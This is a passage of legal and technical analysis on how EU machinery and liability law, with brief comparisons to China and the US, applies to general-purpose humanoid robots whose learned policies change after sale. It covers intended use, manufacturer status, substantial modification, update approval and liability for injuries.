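Testing 10,000 combinations 300 times each would require 3 million attempts. This would take one robot almost six years without a break, or 100 robots three weeks. Testing a random sample would be quicker, but the average result could hide a few very dangerous combinations.

Some research can help with drawing the boundary. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) draws on concepts from ISO 12100 and describes each hazard by type, source and severity, with five grades from negligible to critical. A maker could use this scheme to exclude every object with a critical hazard, if the robot can identify them. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), however, reports that developers often tailor safety measures to one robot, task or environment. It suggests research on separate safety layers between the motor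 control and the task instructions, where a maker would enforce the limits of a class.

A robot that accepts any instruction is hard to reconcile with the rule on defined tasks. If its task is whatever someone tells it to do, no action can fall outside that task, so the rule prohibits nothing. The rule might not apply to a robot whose model no longer learns, under the narrow reading of "self-evolving behaviour". The maker would still have to identify the hazards of every job people could reasonably be expected to request, and a tester could test only a sample of those jobs.

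For the example robot, the class of actions is the best compromise. The closed list would be safer to certify, but the maker would have to extend it whenever a warehouse received a new kind of goods.

### Who is the manufacturer?

A robot without a fixed task often passes through several companies before it starts work. The law makes one of them the manufacturer of the finished machine, and that company normally has to assess the final use.

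| Robot | Likely legal status | Who assesses the final use |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm without a tool or job | Partly completed machinery | The company that builds it into a machine |
| Humanoid lacking only software its maker foresaw | Machinery | The humanoid's maker |
| Finished robot whose buyer fine-tunes the policy | Machinery | The maker if it planned for this; the buyer if it makes a substantial modification |
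| Home humanoid limited to housework | Possibly a household appliance | The humanoid's maker, under electrical or radio law |
| One-off robot for a single research project | Outside the Regulation | The laboratory, as an employer |

According to the Commission's guide, most industrial robots are partly completed machinery until someone builds them into a final machine. Partly completed machinery cannot perform a specific application by itself, and its maker intends it only for incorporation into other machinery or equipment. A robot is complete only if it has a tool or gripper and a control system and can do a specific job by itself.

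The arm's maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, but does not affix a CE marking under machinery law. The new Regulation also requires the arm to meet the relevant parts of Annex III, a requirement the old Directive did not have. The integrator, who chooses the tool and the job, is the manufacturer of the finished machine. A warehouse that integrates an arm for its own use also becomes a manufacturer, even though it does not sell the machine.

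A humanoid with hands and a control system can work alone, so it is hard to present as a part for another machine. Makers might like to present it that way, because somebody else would then have to define the task. Leaving out the person detector would not make it count as a part, because the guide treats a machine that lacks only its protective devices as a complete machine that breaks the rules.

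Article 3(1)(f) of the Machinery Regulation covers a machine, such as a humanoid, that lacks only the software for the application its manufacturer foresaw. *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), by the safety equipment supplier Pilz, confirms that such a product counts as a machine. *The new Machinery Regulation*, a summary by the law firm reuschlaw, adds that the missing software can be control or safety software.

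Recital 19 clarifies that the manufacturer's conformity assessment must include this software. The manufacturer can therefore deliver the humanoid in March and let the customer download the box-moving policy in April only if it has already assessed the robot with that policy.

The provision works badly if the maker expects independent developers to supply policies it has never seen, because the maker has then foreseen no application. The robot is not obviously partly completed machinery either, because uploading software is hardly the same as assembling the robot with other equipment. The most sensible answer is that the manufacturer is the company that combines the robot with a policy and sells the result under its own name. A customer that combines the two for its own use would have the same duties. The policy's developer probably has no duties under machinery law, since the Regulation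 covers separately sold software only if it is a safety component.

**A buyer who fine-tunes an open-weight policy.** Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight policy and train it further. For example, a warehouse might buy a finished robot and fine-tune such a policy to handle glass bottles. If the robot's maker planned for customers to do this, the maker's risk assessment should cover the change. If the maker didn't, and the fine-tuning is a substantial modification, the warehouse becomes the manufacturer and must assess the modified robot.

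The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who become the manufacturer if they modify a product in a way that "might" affect its compliance. A dealer who fine-tunes robots for customers could therefore become the manufacturer when a warehouse making the same change would not. Private users who modify their own robots for their own use never become the manufacturer. The company that published the model's weights is not the manufacturer unless it also sells the robot.

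The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive. The Commission's guide describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking, and does not include electric gardening machines or power tools. A humanoid robot that only washes dishes and vacuums could be an appliance, but one that also mows the lawn or drills holes would be harder to fit within the exclusion.

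A home humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so if it counts as an appliance, radio law replaces machinery law. Its maker could then usually assess its safety without a notified body, even if a self-evolving detector were the only thing that made it stop for people. The rule on task and movement space would not apply. Homes would therefore have fewer specific rules than warehouses, even though children and frail people live in homes. Memmesheimer and colleagues note that industrial test methods assume healthy adult workers who have learned about the risks.

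The manufacturer's stated use determines whether an appliance is for domestic use, but it must match the foreseeable use, so a maker can't label a warehouse robot "domestic" to avoid machinery law. A humanoid that accepts any instruction is more likely to be machinery than one limited to housework, because it is less like a dishwasher. The Commission could settle this in its new guide, but IBF Solutions reported in November that the explanations on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished.

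The exclusion for research machines covers only those specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, and Dassa stresses the word "temporary". According to the Commission's guide, the laboratory must stop using the machine when the project ends. A catalogue humanoid that hundreds of universities buy as general research equipment does not qualify, so its maker must assess it like any other machine. If a laboratory builds a robot for one project and later lends it to a warehouse, the exclusion no longer applies.

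### Integrators in the United States and test scenes in China

In the United States, a warehouse whose supervisors give robots new jobs by voice could take on the integrator's duties under R15.06 several times a day. Nobody will carry out a new risk assessment for each spoken instruction, so the warehouse also needs a list or class of permitted jobs.

China's shared simulation scenes suit versatile robots because the scenes don't depend on what the maker says the robot is for. But they are a closed list chosen by the people who wrote the test, and no known clause limits a robot to those scenes once it is in use.

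### Are narrow uses realistic?

Supporters of narrow declared uses argue that assessors need a stated use to know which objects, people and rooms to include in their tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the requirements for a kitchen robot depend on its intended use and identified hazards, and that assessors have to examine the whole system under its operating conditions. A narrow use also makes responsibility clearer, because a warehouse operator that orders a robot to carry acid knows that this goes beyond what the maker assessed.

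The objection to declaring a narrow use is that it describes a product nobody is buying. Sinha and colleagues say generalist robots are attractive because one system could cook a meal, fold laundry and repair a car. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey, calls the tension between flexible models and deterministic certification one of the core barriers to using VLA models in industry. If makers declare only a few uses but advertise many, the declaration makes nobody safer and mainly helps the makers blame the customer after an accident.

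This criticism is stronger for homes than for warehouses. Warehouse operators are buying humanoids largely to move goods, which a class of actions describes well. Figure AI's household trials covered many different chores, and families will expect a home robot to attempt whatever they ask.

A narrow declaration of intended use is worth accepting only if the robot is built to stay within it. If the example robot's manual allows it to handle only closed boxes, but the robot will pick up a leaking battery on request, the maker has to treat that request as foreseeable misuse and should design the robot not to carry it out. An assessor can check this by asking the robot to pick up the battery.

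## When a robot changes after it is sold

A robot that does not pick up leaking batteries when delivered may do so after its next update. EU machinery law deals with such changes mainly through the concept of substantial modification. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine becomes its legal manufacturer. The old Directive gave little guidance on which changes were substantial, so manufacturers, integrators and safety experts in each country had to judge for themselves, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The new Regulation defines the term, but the definition is easier to apply to guards and steel frames than to neural networks.

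### The test for a substantial modification

In Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation, the European Union set four conditions, and a change must meet all of them:

- It happens after the machine has gone on the market or entered service. Digital changes count as well as physical ones.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
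- It requires either guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or additional measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

Under the timing condition, a change can be a substantial modification only if the robot has already been sold. If the maker of the example robot installs its April weights on robots still in its factory, it is selling a changed design, and every unit must comply when it goes on the market. The April weights may therefore need an ordinary assessment for new robots even if they are not a substantial modification of robots already sold.

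The Regulation does not specify when the manufacturer must have foreseen the change. Manufacturers always plan updates before releasing them, so if planning after the sale were enough, a manufacturer's update could never count as a substantial modification. Recital 32, on foreseen software updates, suggests that the manufacturer must have foreseen the change by the time of sale.

It is also unclear how detailed the plan must be. A plan that promises only new weights every three months gives the dates of the updates but not how the robot will behave after them. A more useful plan would set limits. For example, it could allow updates that let the robot grip other boxes but rule out any that raise its speed or cause it to detect fewer people in a fixed test. An authority could reasonably treat an update outside those limits as unforeseen.

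An increase in risk is easier to establish. Suppose an unplanned update makes the detector miss one person in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000. The risk has increased even if nobody has been hurt yet.

That update may still fail the last condition, which depends on the kind of remedy the robot needs. The maker could deal with the extra misses by retraining the detector or lowering the robot's speed. Neither is a guard or a protective device, so the update would not be a substantial modification, even though it doubled the number of missed people. If the only adequate remedy were a laser scanner connected to the stop controller, the same update would be substantial.

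For a legged robot, the stability part of the condition is easier to meet. Suppose a retrained policy makes a 66-kilogram robot hold a 15-kilogram box 60 centimetres in front of its body instead of 30. The box now shifts the combined centre of mass forward by about 11 centimetres instead of 6, and the robot may need a lower load limit to stay upright. The lower limit is arguably an additional measure to ensure stability, and the text does not require such a measure to involve a guard or a change to the safety controls.

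The test in the Commission's 2021 proposal, as reproduced by EU Monitor, depended on how a change affected the machine's compliance with the safety requirements, so it would have suited learned models better. Recital 26 of the final text, in the version circulated by the Council of the European Union, is also broader than the article. Under the recital, a change is substantial if it requires "new significant protective measures", which are not limited to guards or stability, but the article prevails over the recital. A subgroup working on the Commission's guide is reviewing the topic, according to IBF Solutions, but the chapters published by November did not cover it.

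### Four changes to the example robot

Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine must ensure that it complies, declare this on their sole responsibility and apply the relevant conformity assessment procedure. If the machine is part of a larger assembly, they do not have to repeat tests on the machines that the change does not affect.

| Change | Substantial modification? | Manufacturer | New assessment? |
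|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's quarterly weights, within the original plan | No | The maker | No, but a certified detector may need an addition to its certificate |
| Warehouse fine-tunes the policy to handle glass bottles | If the maker did not plan for it and it requires the listed safeguards | The warehouse, if substantial | Yes, if substantial |
| Robot learns on site, as designed | No | The maker | No, but the maker must correct dangerous behaviour |
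| Worker teaches a new task by demonstration | Not within the permitted tasks; otherwise, if it requires the listed safeguards | The warehouse, if substantial | Yes, if substantial |

Installing the quarterly weights can still count as a substantial modification if they go beyond the plan. For example, the maker might decide after the sale to let robots carry 25 kilograms instead of 15. If the heavier load required new stability measures, the maker would have to reassess the modified robots.

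The warehouse's fine-tuning creates a new hazard, because the robot may now break a bottle near someone. The warehouse becomes the manufacturer if protecting people requires a screen with a gate that stops the robot, but not if gloves and safety glasses are enough. As the manufacturer, it would have to produce technical documentation for a robot it did not design. The Regulation gives authorities, but not customers, a right of access to the original maker's technical file.

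Learning that happens on the robot is harder to fit into the law, because Article 18 applies to a "natural or legal person" who carries out a modification, and a robot is neither. A maker that designed the robot to learn foresaw the change and had to include the intended evolution in its risk assessment. If the robot then learns to save time by passing close to people, this is better understood as a fault in the maker's design than as a modification by the warehouse, since the control system should have prevented it.

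Teaching a robot by demonstration is ordinary use if the manual allows it and the new job stays within the permitted class of actions. But a worker might teach the robot to feed cardboard into a baler, a press that compacts waste. To make this safe, the warehouse might have to connect the two machines so that opening the baler's gate also stops the robot. That would change the safety control system, so the warehouse could become the manufacturer. Even if that change didn't make it the manufacturer, combining the machines could, because the Regulation counts machines that are arranged and controlled to work as a whole as a new machine.

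The manufacturer still has other duties when a change does not meet the definition. If it has reason to believe that its machines do not comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall them, and it must tell the authorities if they present a risk. These duties should also apply to a robot that stops complying after an update. The law covers less when a customer makes the change. If a customer's fine-tuning raises the risk but requires none of the listed safeguards, nobody has to repeat the product assessment, and workers depend on their employer's general duties.

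### Rules for machines that keep changing

Annex III also contains design rules for changes after sale. One bans dangerous changes to the machine's settings, including changes it makes itself during a learning phase.

This is easy to apply to a single number. Suppose the example robot learns from experience how far away a person should be when it starts to brake. Its risk assessment requires at least 3.6 metres, so the controller can use

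braking distance = max(learned distance, 3.6 m)

Learning can then make the robot brake earlier but never later. A neural network's weights can't be limited in the same way, because no single weight determines when the robot brakes. The maker would have to use a separate controller to limit what the network can do, or test each new set of weights.

The control system must be able to log the versions of safety software uploaded after sale and keep each record for five years after the upload. If the safety software is updated quarterly, the log will hold about 20 versions. The rule probably covers the weights of the person detector, but it does not cover the VLA policy unless that policy performs a safety function.

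A broader rule partly fills this gap by requiring the machine to collect evidence of any modification to its installed software, which would include the VLA policy. The rule doesn't say how long that evidence must be stored. The machine must also be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. After an accident, an investigator should therefore be able to find the detector's version on the robot itself. China's identity code does not record that version.

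For self-evolving machines, the one-year record of safety decisions adds information about what the software did, but the Regulation does not specify how detailed it must be. If a person was present, an entry reading "no person detected" shows that the detector failed, but investigators would probably need the camera image to find out why. Even short entries can produce a large record. Eide and Holt calculate that one reading a second produces about 150 million entries over five years for each quantity an operator monitors.

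The Regulation requires that it be possible to correct a self-evolving machine at all times, but it does not explain what counts as a correction. One sensible design would keep the last approved weights on the robot, so that the warehouse could restore them without an internet connection or the maker's help. If the robot also stores what it has learned about its surroundings, staff would need a way to erase that too, because restoring the weights would not remove it.

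### The AI Act's exemption for planned changes

The AI Act defines a substantial modification separately, in Article 3(23), as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The change does not have to require a new guard, so an unplanned update that doubled the detector's misses could count under the AI Act but not under machinery law.

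Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the system learns are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the initial assessment. A provider could, for example, specify that a detector will adapt to the lighting in each building and set the accuracy it must keep.

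This exemption no longer applies directly to machines. The AI omnibus did not keep Article 43 in force for them, and the article is not among the provisions that the Commission must reflect in machinery law by August 2028. The AI Act's documentation rules are among those provisions, and they require providers to describe planned changes. Robot makers could therefore have to document such changes without receiving the exemption.

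Machinery law already excludes changes the manufacturer planned from its definition of a substantial modification. But even a planned change to a detector with a type-examination certificate may need the notified body's approval. An exemption from that approval would most help manufacturers that update their detectors often.

Planning is also difficult when behaviour drifts gradually. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines the boundary between adaptation that a provider anticipated and a substantial modification. It concludes that high-risk AI agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour drifts. The paper is a legal analysis, mainly of software agents in offices, and contains no tests on robots. Its conclusion still matters for robots, because a maker needs a record of a change to show that it stayed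 within the plan.

### Approving the update process

Approving the process that produces updates, instead of each new version, would let makers release improvements faster. In Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that improve after deployment, the authors describe a robot at update step τ as

s_τ = (π, Φ, M, W, B)

The letters stand for the robot's policy, perception, memory, planning workflow and body. The robot's experience leads to a proposed new state, and a safety gate decides whether to adopt it:

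adopt s_τ₊₁ only if s_τ₊₁ ∈ C(s_τ)

Here C(s_τ) is the set of changes permissible from the current state. The state stays fixed while the robot works and changes only at updates, which come hours or months apart. Between updates, an assessor could therefore test the robot like any other machine. A notified body could also examine the gate once and let the maker release any version that passes it.

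The survey proposes using a world model as the gate. This is a learned simulator that predicts the results of the robot's actions, and it would work within limits set by human oversight. A mistake in the world model could let a dangerous update through, so the maker would have to show that another learned system was reliable enough. The survey also finds that existing systems do not explicitly prevent an update from making a robot lose a safety-critical ability.

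Average results can hide such losses. Suppose a maker tests two versions of its detector on the same recordings. The old version misses 100 people, and the new one detects 60 of them but misses 20 people whom the old one detected:

100 − 60 + 20 = 60 misses

The new version is better overall, but the 20 new misses may all involve workers carrying ladders. Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures of a robot's development over time, one of which is how often updates make safety worse. They found no benchmark designed for self-evolving humanoids. Most humanoids' behaviour is still fixed after deployment, so there is also little experience to base one on.

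Even a good fixed test loses value if the maker uses it too often. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and the maker tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A notified body that approves an update process should keep some test scenes secret and replace them regularly. It should also limit how many candidate updates the maker may submit.

### Checking only what changed

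A cheaper approach is to repeat only the tests whose results a change could affect. Nguyen and colleagues report that developers increasingly put changes into small, reversible modules instead of altering a model's main weights. This makes a bad update easier to undo, but a small module can still influence the robot's response to every scene, so developers cannot judge from its size how much to retest. The effects of a new warehouse map are easier to isolate if the software uses the map only to choose routes.

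In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt propose monitoring robots continuously and doing a full evaluation only when certain warning signs appear. For robots that keep learning, they would compare the changes with a range approved in advance. They take this idea from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets makers of medical devices agree a plan for future changes. After a confirmed failure, a robot would have to pass a test for that failure before being recertified.

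Eide and Holt propose basing a robot's permissions on its worst confirmed behaviour, not its average. If one low score were enough to restrict a robot, every robot would eventually be restricted, because sensors sometimes give false readings. If one reading in 1,000 is falsely low, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 1,000 readings and over 99% after 5,000. Eide and Holt would therefore not act on a low reading until a second observation or other evidence confirmed it. Permissions would be reduced automatically, but expanding them would require a human decision.

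An earlier proposal in *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) limits a robot's autonomy according to how it learns, on a scale from A0 (remote control) to A5 (no supervision or limits). Robots with frozen models or controlled updates could reach A4. A robot that learns on site could reach only A3, and one that learns from a fleet only A2, unless each site controls the updates. The example robot would be limited to A2 if its maker trained new weights on fleet data and sent them out without a check at each warehouse.

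To earn A3 in an institution such as a care home, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one intervention in 400 hours. This is weak evidence, because a robot with that record could, at 95% confidence, have a true rate of up to about 1.2 per 100 hours, almost five times the limit.

Neither paper tested its scheme on a robot. *ARC* cites experiments by Google DeepMind in which leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, broke at least 30% of the safety constraints for a particular robot body. These results support testing the models but do not show that the proposed autonomy limits are right. Eide and Holt call the thresholds in *ARC* informed proposals, and *ARC-2* describes the lack of empirical validation as the most important gap. They also have an interest in the result, because their company, Wybe Labs, developed two of *ARC*'s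 three layers.

Notified bodies should not rely on either scheme yet. They could instead require every new version to pass fixed safety tests as part of a quality system approved under module H. Continuous monitoring would also help, but it detects some failures only after people have been exposed to them.

### Who pays when an update causes an injury

The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must generally prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

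The directive treats software as a product, so a company that sells a robot policy separately can be liable for a defect in it, even though the company probably has no duties under machinery law. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a robot maker that builds such software into its product remains liable for the robot.

When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. The maker of the example robot could not avoid liability simply by arguing that the robot had taught itself to take a dangerous shortcut.

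A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect results from software within the maker's control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Suppose a maker sells a robot in January and updates its learned weights in April. If the new weights cause an accident in May, the maker cannot defend itself by showing that the January version was safe. A maker also risks liability if it finds a serious weakness in its detector and leaves robots in use without correcting it.

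A warehouse that fine-tunes the policy itself does not become liable as a manufacturer if the fine-tuning requires none of the listed safeguards. This is because the directive uses the definition of substantial modification in a product's safety law, where that law has one, so the gap in machinery law is also a gap in liability law. The maker may be able to argue that the defect arose after the sale and outside its control, unless it authorised the fine-tuning. An injured worker could then have to rely on national rules about employers and workplace accidents.

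Injured people may also have trouble getting evidence. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. But injured people generally have three years to bring a claim, while machinery law requires the record of a robot's safety decisions to be kept for only one year. A maker might also argue that a claimant cannot have the record because it is meant only for authorities. A court may well reject that argument, but the maker could already have deleted the data.

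### Updates in China and the United States

In China, no known clause of the six humanoid standards requires new tests after an update, and US law does not require anyone to approve new weights. In both countries, a warehouse operator that wants to test new weights before they are installed on its robots, or to keep the old weights, has to secure that right in its contract.
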